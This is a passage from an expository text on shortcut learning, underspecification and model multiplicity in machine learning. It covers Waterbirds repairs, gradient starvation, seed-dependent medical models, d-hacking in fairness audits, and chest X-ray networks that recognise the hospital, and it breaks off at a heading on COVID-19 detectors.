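Shah and colleagues demonstrated an extreme form of this bias in 2020, using images made of two pictures stacked vertically. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) repeated the experiment. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half came from a pair that is harder to tell apart, such as a coat or a dress. When both halves perfectly predicted the label in training, the network relied on the digit alone and scored 0% on test images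 in which the two halves disagreed.

Simplicity bias does not fully explain the Waterbirds result, because the simple pattern is wrong on 240 of the training images. A network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the usual test images and 93.7% when the birds were shown on plain grey. For a network that had seen no mismatched images in training, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background when one was present.

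The networks had already trained on ImageNet, which has many categories of bird, so they may have learned most of the features they needed before training on Waterbirds. But the domino networks had no such pretraining, and their internal features still usually contained enough information to identify the harder half of the image too. The exception was the hardest pair, cars and trucks, when the digit predicted the label perfectly.

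### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is a more specific explanation of how learning an easy feature hinders learning a harder one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term. Training changes each parameter in proportion to the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that parameter would change the loss. Once the network has made the loss small by using one feature, the gradient is too small for it to learn much about the others.

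Logistic regression with two features is enough to show the effect. Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The bird feature f is also +1 or −1, and the background feature b is +3 for water and −3 for land, because the background is a stronger signal. The model computes a score

s = w_f × f + w_b × b

and gives the probability of a waterbird as 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The loss is ln(1 + e^(−ys)), and gradient descent changes the two weights at these rates:

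- rate of change of w_f = y × f / (1 + e^(ys))
- rate of change of w_b = y × b / (1 + e^(ys))

Suppose that every background matches its bird and that both weights start at zero. The background's weight grows three times as fast as the bird's, and b is three times as large as f, so the background contributes nine times as much to the score. When a waterbird on water reaches a score of 5, a probability of 99.3%, 4.5 of that score comes from the background and 0.5 from the bird. The shared factor 1/(1 + e^(ys)) has by then fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067, so both weights grow about 75 times more slowly than at the start. A waterbird on land would now score 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, and the model would give the right answer a probability of only 1.8%.

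In the original derivation, the neglected feature is rarer rather than weaker. One feature appears in every example of a class and another in only a fraction λ of them, and neither appears in the other class. If training stops when the model is 1 − δ confident about every example of the class, its confidence in an example that has only the rarer feature is at most

1 / (1 + e^(−λ ln((1 − δ)/δ)))

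With λ = 0.1 and a confidence of 99.99%, the limit is 72%, even though the rarer feature, when present, always indicates the correct class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening the dogs and darkening the cats. It scored 100% on new photographs altered in the same way but 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined the idea formally. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the trained network's response to j. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning that learning one affects the learning of the other. The proof covers two features, two classes and an idealised, extremely wide network. It also suggested penalising large scores instead of large weights, so that a strong feature stops growing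 before it has used up the gradient. They noted that neglecting weaker features may prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is equally reliable in training and in use.

Starvation alone cannot explain Waterbirds either. In the example above, a mismatched image has a large loss, so it would push the bird's weight up about 147 times as hard as a matched one. Even at 5% of the data, such images would supply most of the gradient, and the bird's weight would recover. But a large network can also reduce the loss on these images by memorising their incidental details. This would fit the perfect training accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues observed, and it would leave little gradient to strengthen the bird feature.

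### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, pointed out that explanations based on simplicity usually assume that the shortcut predicts the label perfectly and is easier to learn than the real feature. They studied linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks to look for causes that remain when neither assumption holds.

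The easiest such task has four distinct points, with the bird on the horizontal axis, at +1 or −1, and the background on the vertical axis, at +B or −B. Given unlimited time, gradient descent on the logistic loss would converge to the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest points. Here that boundary is a vertical line through the middle, which ignores the background however rare the mismatched points are. Nagarajan and colleagues identified two reasons why the shortcut does harm even though, by this argument, it should not.

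The **geometric skew** arises because real birds vary. A classifier needs larger weights to separate a large collection of images by a fixed margin than to separate a small one. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this on image datasets and took it as given, though they suspect that larger collections simply contain more unusual examples. Let ‖w_all‖ be the size of the weights needed to separate all the images by the bird alone, and ‖w_min‖ the size needed for just the mismatched ones. Since there are few mismatched images, ‖w_min‖ is much smaller. The max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights that does the job, so it uses the background for the matched majority and modest bird weights for the rest. With B = 1, the weight on the background, w_sp, satisfies

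1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ w_sp ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1

If ‖w_min‖ were 4% of ‖w_all‖, the background's weight would be at least 0.6. Swapping the background would then lower a bird's score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an image with the minimum margin of 1. If ‖w_min‖ and ‖w_all‖ were equal, the upper limit on the background's weight would be zero.

The **statistical skew** arises because training stops after a finite time, and it affects even the four-point task. At the start, every image pulls on the weights equally hard. If a share p of the images match, the average pull on the background's weight is (2p − 1)B, or 0.9B when p = 0.95. The pull on the bird's weight is 1. Further training would correct the mistake, but only slowly, because the gradient shrinks as the loss does. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's influence relative to the bird's falls only in proportion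 to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time, such as from a thousand steps to a million. The influence also starts higher when p is higher.

To check this in real networks, researchers took datasets with equal numbers of matched and mismatched images and copied the matched ones until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying leaves the geometry unchanged, but the networks still relied more on the shortcut, so the statistical skew was enough to cause the problem.

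Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that a linear classifier on these easy tasks does not use the shortcut when neither skew is present. The tasks assume that the classifier receives the bird and the background as separate inputs, but a real network has to separate them itself from the pixels. Nagarajan and colleagues expect more causes of shortcut use in harder tasks and doubt that one remedy will work for all of them.

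### Repairs that use group labels

The obvious repair is **group reweighting**, which makes rare groups count for more:

minimise (1/N) × the sum over images of (N/n_g) × loss

Here n_g is the number of training images in the image's group. One waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues drew images from each group equally often. With the best settings they tried, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0%.

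Equal weights do not guarantee equal results, because some groups are harder than others. On a language task in which the word "never" was the shortcut for a contradiction, reweighting gave a slightly lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, 64.8% against 66.4%. **Group distributionally robust optimisation**, or group DRO, deals with this by minimising the largest group loss:

minimise the maximum over groups g of (1/n_g) × the sum of the losses in group g

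The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high losses, then adjusts the network's parameters according to those weights, so training shifts toward whichever group has the highest loss. This method reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on the language task.

Group DRO works well only if something stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly. A network that has memorised every image has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce. On a dataset of celebrity faces in which sex was a shortcut for predicting hair colour, group DRO with standard settings had the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training, 41.1%. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues raised the usual penalty on large weights ten-thousandfold. Group DRO then scored 84.6% on the worst group, while ordinary training fell to 21.3% because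 the network could no longer memorise the mismatched images and misclassified most of them. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training images in the group, makes small groups a higher priority and raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

The geometric skew may explain why reweighting has a similar weakness. Showing the network the same 56 waterbirds more often removes the statistical skew but not the geometric one, because it adds no new birds for the network to separate.

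Kirichenko and colleagues found that the earlier layers of an ordinary network already extract the features needed to recognise the birds. The final layer computes a weighted sum of the extracted features, so their method, **last-layer retraining**, repairs the network by changing only those weights.

1. Train the network on all the training data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest, which turns each image into a list of features z(x).
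3. Take a small set of other images with equal numbers from each group, so that the background no longer predicts the label.
4. Fit a new final layer to them by logistic regression, minimising the average loss of w · z(x) plus λ × the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty removes features that contribute little.

Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced images from the validation set, which developers normally use only to choose settings. They repeated the fit ten times, each time with a different balanced sample, and averaged the weights.

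| Method | Images that need group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Sagawa and colleagues) | Validation | 63.7% | 97.0% |
| Group reweighting (Sagawa and colleagues) | Training and validation | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | Training and validation | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary training (Kirichenko and colleagues) | None | 74.9% | 98.1% |
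| Last-layer retraining (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Validation | 92.9% | 94.2% |

The averages are weighted by each group's share of the training data, where the background matches the type of bird 95% of the time, so a network that stops using the background loses a few points of average accuracy. The two ordinary networks differ by only about one point on average but by 11 points on the worst group, an example of underspecification. Small differences between repairs from different laboratories are therefore weak evidence that one repair is better than another.

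In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data. They concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but that the model remains susceptible to shortcuts.

### Repairs without group labels

All these repairs need someone to identify the shortcut and then label each image for it. That is easy in Waterbirds because its makers chose each background. A hospital would first have to discover that its network was relying on, say, a scanner's markings, and then record which markings appear on thousands of scans.

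Several methods try to infer the groups instead. Just Train Twice, from 2021, trains a network briefly, assumes that the images the network gets wrong are mostly mismatched, and gives them extra weight in a second round of training. Kirichenko and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.7%. The method still needs group labels for the validation images, because developers use them to decide when to stop the first round, which must end before the network memorises the mismatched images.

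In August 2026, Kumar proposed a method that uses a fully trained network and no group labels. It blurs each training image and records whether the network's answer changes. Kumar reasons that the network classifies matched images by a general rule that still works after blurring, but has memorised mismatched images by details that blurring removes. The answer changed for about 70% of the mismatched images, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then divided the images of each bird type by whether the answer had changed, and retrained the network with equal weight on the four resulting groups.

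Reweighting with the inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, about four-fifths of the gain from reweighting with the true labels, which reached 85.8%. It worked this well even though only 169 of the 462 images that the method flagged were mismatched, presumably because giving a matched image extra weight does little harm. Accuracy for landbirds on water rose much less, from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% when using the true labels.

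This is a single training run on one dataset, and Kumar did not compare the method with competing published methods. Blurring may also suit Waterbirds unusually well, because it hides the details of a bird but leaves forest green and water blue. If the shortcut were a small marker in the corner of an X-ray, blurring could erase the marker, and the method might flag the wrong images.

### Choosing a model with few mismatched images

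The validation set in Waterbirds also makes repairs look easier than they are. Sagawa and colleagues gave half the validation birds of each type a mismatched background, so developers can measure worst-group accuracy well and pick the settings that maximise it. They acknowledged that this would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set, which a developer would get by setting aside a random part of the training data.

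If the 1,199 validation images had the same mix as the training set, only about 14 would be waterbirds on land. Each would change that group's accuracy by seven percentage points. A model with a true accuracy of 80% could easily score 70% or 90% by chance, so a developer could not reliably tell Kumar's repair from group DRO by these scores.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested repairs with little data and the same strong shortcut in the training and validation sets. They found that models and settings could not be chosen reliably with so few mismatched images. They also tried to label the groups automatically, using a program that maps which parts of each image influenced the network and sorts the maps into clusters. The program worked poorly when the features were complex or the mismatched groups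 were very small.

Delzer and Bender found that the most consistent method in their comparison was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered copies of images to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the label. They also tested methods that suppress the shortcut in the network's internal features, much as some researchers try to remove demographic information from medical models.

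The training images in a small group may also not represent that group well. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing repairs lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within Waterbirds' smaller groups changed between training and testing. This is unsurprising, since 56 images cannot show many gulls, pelicans, puffins and mallards in varied poses.

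### Are equal groups the right target?

Reweighting and last-layer retraining both aim to give each group equal influence. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, asked whether equal groups are the best training data. In a simplified mathematical model, equal groups gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across the four groups, but a tenth of the mixes they tried, including some very unequal ones, gave at least 91.8%. They then trained networks on 343 mixes of a Waterbirds-like dataset and of three others, and again found many unequal mixes that matched or beat the equal one.

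They also worked out which change to a given mix should raise accuracy fastest. From one skewed starting point, repeating images until the groups were equal left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, at 36.6% compared with 37.6% before. Repeating images to reach the unequal mix given by their formula raised it to 54.1%. That is still poor, but it suggests that a hospital that cannot find enough patients of a rare kind may not need equal numbers of each kind.

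For some groups, their share of the training data hardly affects the model's accuracy on them. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) adapted pretrained models to data in which a given group's share ranged from none to all of the examples. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any from that source.

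Neither a group's original share of the data nor the model's initial accuracy on that group consistently predicted whether it would benefit from more examples. Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on how differently the pretrained model represents the groups. If it turns the X-rays of old and young patients into similar features, what the final layer learns from one group also works for the other. They proved a version of this for models in which only the final layer changes. The mix of groups should matter in Waterbirds, since almost any network would represent forest and water very differently.

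### Shortcuts in large vision-language models

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are trained on data less skewed than Waterbirds. They may still pick up misleading associations from images on the internet, where people with umbrellas are usually standing in the rain. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents SpuriVerse, a test for such associations.

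Yang and colleagues began with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, out of 55,911 in existing tests. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain, such as ski poles held by someone who was walking. For each one, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three leading models by 30 points or more. This left 124 cues, each with the original image and ten generated ones.

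All fifteen models tested scored between 15.3% and 37.9% on the original images, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. The scores on the original images are low partly because the questions were selected from those GPT-4o had got wrong, and other models may share its weaknesses. The generated images avoid some of this problem. On those, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions.

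The 124 cues account for about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. The true share is probably higher because the selection was strict, but SpuriVerse does not measure how often these cues mislead models in everyday use. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and far more capable ones have since replaced them, so the scores do not describe current systems.

Instructing GPT-4o to first describe possible misleading cues and then answer without relying on them raised its accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%. Further training produced a larger gain in a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Yang and colleagues trained it on generated images for some of the cues and tested it on the others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so what it learned also applied to cues it had not been trained on. However, its performance on ordinary questions dropped by 14%, which suggests that it had been relying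 on shortcuts for some of its correct answers.

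## Retraining with a new random seed: equal test scores, different failures

The two ordinary Waterbirds networks that performed so differently on the worst group came from different laboratories, which may have used different settings. But such differences can appear even when only the random seed changes. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, which sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained Google's medical networks repeatedly with different seeds to see how much the choice mattered.

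### What underspecification is

A pipeline is the full procedure for training and validating a model. It is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If h* is the model with the lowest average loss L, the models that count as equally good are those with

L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. The trouble starts when its members behave differently on other data.

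D'Amour and colleagues introduce the idea with a standard model of epidemics. Each infected person at first infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average, so the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Suppose the early case counts give a rate of 0.2. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 fit this rate equally well, so nobody can tell from the early counts which pair is right. With the first pair, each infected person infects three others (β × D) and the epidemic eventually reaches 94% of the population, while with the second, each infects 1.4 others and it reaches 51%.

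This differs from overfitting, in which a model fits accidental details of its training examples and then does worse on held-out examples from the same source. An ordinary test set detects overfitting, but both versions of the epidemic model would pass such a test.

Underspecification also differs from the usual problem with shortcuts, which D'Amour and colleagues class as a structural mismatch between the training data and the data in use. With the collapsed-lung X-rays, a model that ignores chest tubes may score lower than one that detects them, so training favours the wrong model and a new seed will probably produce another tube detector. In an underspecified pipeline, a model that would work elsewhere is among the top scorers, but nothing in training favours it over the others. Retraining several times is therefore a rough way to tell the two problems apart. If every copy fails at a new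 hospital, the cause is probably structural, or the new images are harder. If only some copies fail, the pipeline is underspecified. The two problems can overlap, because the seed may affect how heavily a network relies on a shortcut.

### Cameras, skin types and kidney records

In the first medical experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. All ten started from the same network pretrained on ImageNet, and only the seed for the medical training differed. They tested the copies on images from five types of camera, one of them absent from the training data. AUROC varied more between copies on the unseen camera than on the ordinary test set. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic with the new camera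 could therefore refer more or fewer patients to a specialist depending on which copy it received.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained ten copies of a network that identifies skin conditions from photographs, and sorted the test images by the patient's skin type. The copies' accuracy varied more on individual skin types than on the whole test set, and a copy that did well on one skin type did not necessarily do well on the others. Some extra variation is expected because each skin type has fewer test images. Still, a developer who chose a copy by its overall accuracy would also have unknowingly chosen which patients it served best.

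In the third, the models used electronic health records to predict whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within 48 hours. The 15 models came from training three types of recurrent network (a network that processes a record in time order) with five seeds each. Hospital records reflect the hospital's routines as well as the patient's health. Staff draw blood at certain hours, and doctors order more tests when they are worried. A model can use such patterns, which would change if the hospital reorganised its work.

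D'Amour and colleagues simulated a reorganisation by altering the time of day in the test records. In a second version, they also altered the selection of lab tests. Two models that differed only in their random seed reversed their predictions for different numbers of cases, and mostly for different patients. Because the changes were artificial, the experiment shows what the models relied on but not how much accuracy they would lose in a real reorganisation.

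In the same paper's ImageNet experiments, the accuracy of 50 copies of a ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test and 2.4 points on pixelated images. But the copies scored nearly the same as one another on ObjectNet, so a shift in the data can lower every copy's accuracy without widening the gaps between their scores.

### Why an ordinary test set cannot choose

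An ordinary test estimates a model's loss on the training distribution, where the copies are equal by definition. More test images of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) found that validation scores predicted test scores poorly, even on the same kind of data. The researchers trained 50 copies of each of four types of network on each of five collections of medical images, changing only the random starting values of the last layer. Copies that did well on the validation images often did worse on the test images, and vice versa. The copy used to tune the settings was no better than the rest.

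A stress test adds a requirement that the ordinary test leaves out. It can report results separately for each subgroup, as in the skin experiment, use data from a new source, such as the fifth camera, or alter an input in a way that should not matter and check whether the prediction changes, as in the kidney experiment. Since many models have the same accuracy on the ordinary test, a developer may be able to add such a requirement without lowering that accuracy. But someone has to think of the requirement, and a network that works on the fifth camera may still fail on another new one.

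### One patient, two answers

Even without any shift in the data, equally accurate models can give the same person different answers. Lockfisch and colleagues counted an image as affected if the 50 copies did not all agree on it. By that measure, the seed affected 1.2% of blood-cell images for one type of network and 50% of breast ultrasounds for another.

The 50% figure overstates the chance that two clinics with different copies would disagree about a given scan. With only two possible labels, two models disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. These copies were wrong on 11.5% of the images on average, so two of them would disagree on at most 23% on average. The ultrasound dataset also had only 546 training images and 156 test images. Accuracy differed by up to 16 percentage points between copies of one network, yet the main statistical test found no significant difference between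 them. Models may therefore be called "equally good" merely because the test set was too small to rank them.

A larger network reduced disagreement among the copies where it also improved accuracy. On the breast ultrasounds, a network with nearly four times as many parameters raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and increased the share of images on which all copies agreed by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, neither figure changed much.

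Lockfisch and colleagues also tried groups of two, five or ten copies that answered only when all the copies agreed and referred the remaining patients to a doctor. This made the answers more accurate and usually more consistent, but it cannot catch errors that all the copies share, and such errors persisted on the X-rays.

Patients whose predicted risk is near a decision threshold are most at risk of an arbitrary decision. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) found this in simulated patients and in the clinical dataset GUSTO-I. Changing only the seed changed individual patients' predicted risks, and the changes were larger for neural networks than for logistic regression. *Identify the underlying true model from other models for clinical practice* (2025) mentions a British guideline that recommends statins to patients whose predicted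 risk of cardiovascular disease is above 10%. If one model puts a patient's risk at 9% and another at 11%, the patient meets the guideline's threshold only if the second model is used.

The most detailed recent evidence on legal decisions is reassuring, though it doesn't come from deep networks. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. They built 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of the people released in 2019, and all the disagreements involved about 30% of those people, most of them close to the threshold. The models were simple scoring rules that add up points, and a worse record could never lower the score, which probably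 left less room for disagreement than a deep network would have.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with a single scoring rule, this lowered the false positive rate from 43.0% to 27.8% and raised the false negative rate from 17.0% to 31.1%. Accuracy rose from 64.6% to 71.2%. They attribute the gain partly to most people not reoffending, and partly to a lack of recent non-reoffenders in the training data, because it takes five years to confirm that someone has not reoffended. A single model with a higher threshold might therefore have gained some of the same accuracy.

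*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) repeats a comparison between such models and a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin, except that the developer flips it in advance. The comparison holds only if the model's output decides the case. Doctors and judges usually see other evidence too, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom tested whether differences between models change people's final decisions.

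### The search for a less discriminatory model

The existence of many equally accurate models can also help people, because some of the models may treat groups more equally than others. US discrimination law offers a way to use this. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) sets out the three steps of an employment case:

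1. The plaintiff shows that a seemingly neutral practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group.
2. The employer may reply that the practice serves an important and legitimate business goal.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve that goal equally well with less disparate impact.

Suppose an employer's model selects 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. If a second model is just as accurate but selects 60% of men and 55% of women, the ratio is 0.92, and the employer will struggle to explain why it needs the first model.

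According to *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), Emily Black and other scholars argue that since equally accurate alternative models usually exist, a company should have to look for a fairer one before it can claim business necessity. To keep such a search from going on forever, *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a stopping rule, under which a company keeps training models only as long as the expected reduction in disparity is large enough to justify the effort.

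In 2024, *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* reported that a range of federal and state regulators were telling firms to search for such models. Federal policy has since reversed. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate-impact liability from its credit rules. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over this change on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from an organisation that represents them). Theirs was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). Workers can still sue over disparate impact in employment, because the doctrine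 is part of a federal statute there.

### D-hacking

Even a firm that searches in good faith for a fairer model may find one that only looks fairer. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls this discrimination hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result.

Suppose a firm trains 100 models, each with a true gap of 8 percentage points between two groups' false negative rates, and picks the one with the smallest measured gap. If each group has about 350 true positives in the test set and the rates are around 20%, chance alone gives the measured gap a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the chance errors were independent, the smallest of the 100 measured gaps would be about 0.5 points, or 2.5 standard deviations below the true gap. The firm would report that it had almost eliminated the gap, but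 in use the gap would still be 8 points. In practice the models share a test set, so their chance errors are partly the same and the firm would understate the gap by less.

Black and colleagues used mortgage applications from Boston to demonstrate the problem. They trained four types of model to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women, and repeated this for ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

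| Model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on the division where logistic regression did best |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair model on average, but a firm that reported only the last column could present it as the fairest.

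Distribution shift makes the problem worse. When Black and colleagues trained models on applications from the county that contains Boston and tested them on a more rural area nearby, the gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7% to 30.6%. In a second test, they trained models to predict income in California and tested them in Tennessee. The gap grew for all four types of model in both tests, and the model that had seemed fairest in the original location was not the fairest in the new one.

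They argue that courts already require plaintiffs to show that a disparity is not just chance, so a firm that claims its model is fair should meet a similar standard. At a minimum, they want firms to measure fairness as carefully as accuracy, by testing on several divisions of the data and reporting confidence intervals. They also suggest that firms record every analysis they try and commit to a fairness test in advance. Vendors whose models will be used on varied populations should supply a tool that lets customers check fairness on their own data, if necessary after labelling a small sample by hand.

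Black and colleagues propose that in regulated fields, the regulator run its own stress tests on a hypothetical population that the firm has not seen. Firms can gradually overfit even to a hidden test set if they receive scores often enough, so the regulator would have to update the data regularly or rotate between several sets.

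## Chest X-rays and tissue slides from new hospitals: networks that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested whether deep networks for X-rays work at hospitals that supplied none of the training data. They believed this was the first such test. Their networks often did worse at those hospitals. One likely reason is that a network can identify which hospital an X-ray came from and use that to predict disease.

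### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Average age of patients | X-rays labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 46.9 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 63.2 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 49.6 | 1.0% |

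Zech and colleagues started with a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained one copy on the NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai's and one on both, then tested all three on patients who were not in the training data. The table gives each network's AUROC.

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
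| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did significantly worse on the other hospital's X-rays than on their own. Both also scored lower on Indiana's X-rays, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, too few to rule out chance.

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test, but only 0.733 on the NIH part and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part. Within each hospital, it did about as well as the network trained only there. The additional data had mainly made it better at ranking patients from one hospital against patients from the other.

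### How the hospital became a predictor of disease

1. The two training hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia. The odds that an X-ray was positive were 34.2 to 65.8 at Mount Sinai and 1.2 to 98.8 at NIH, a 43-fold difference.
2. The images contained signs of their origin. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to name the hospital system, it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images.
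3. A pneumonia network could therefore lower its training loss by raising the score of every image that had Mount Sinai's signs, whatever the lungs looked like.
4. The combined test set had the same link between hospital and disease, so this also raised the test score.
5. At Indiana the link did not exist, and the AUROC fell to 0.815.

The hospital alone is a strong predictor on the combined test. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUROC of 0.861. About 92% of the positive test images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negative ones from NIH, so the rule ranks a random positive above a random negative with probability 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.736. Both images come from the same hospital with probability 0.248, and these ties count as half, which gives an AUROC of 0.736 + 0.248/2 = 0.86.

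The most obvious cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping the corners would not have solved the problem. They suspect the cause is subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

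Training on images from a single hospital would not remove such cues either. In a test on 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai, a network distinguished those taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without an error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only later, when they looked through the images by hand.

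To test the explanation, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but they varied how many of the pneumonia patients came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on both hospitals combined | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
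| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the networks did about as well at Indiana as on the combined test. The more the rates differed, the better the networks scored on the combined test, which is strong evidence that they used the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence that this made them worse at Indiana is weaker, because the confidence intervals there are wide (0.55 to 0.73 in the last row and 0.65 to 0.82 in the balanced one). In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals even had the highest AUROC of the three at Indiana. The harm is clearer for a buyer who relies on the combined test, because they would expect an AUROC of 0.931 and get 0.815 at Indiana.

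Shortcuts may not explain all of the drop in performance between hospitals. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two hospital systems had stricter labels. This difference in labelling is partly a concept shift, and it would lower the score of even a network that used no shortcuts.

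### COVID-19 detectors in 2020

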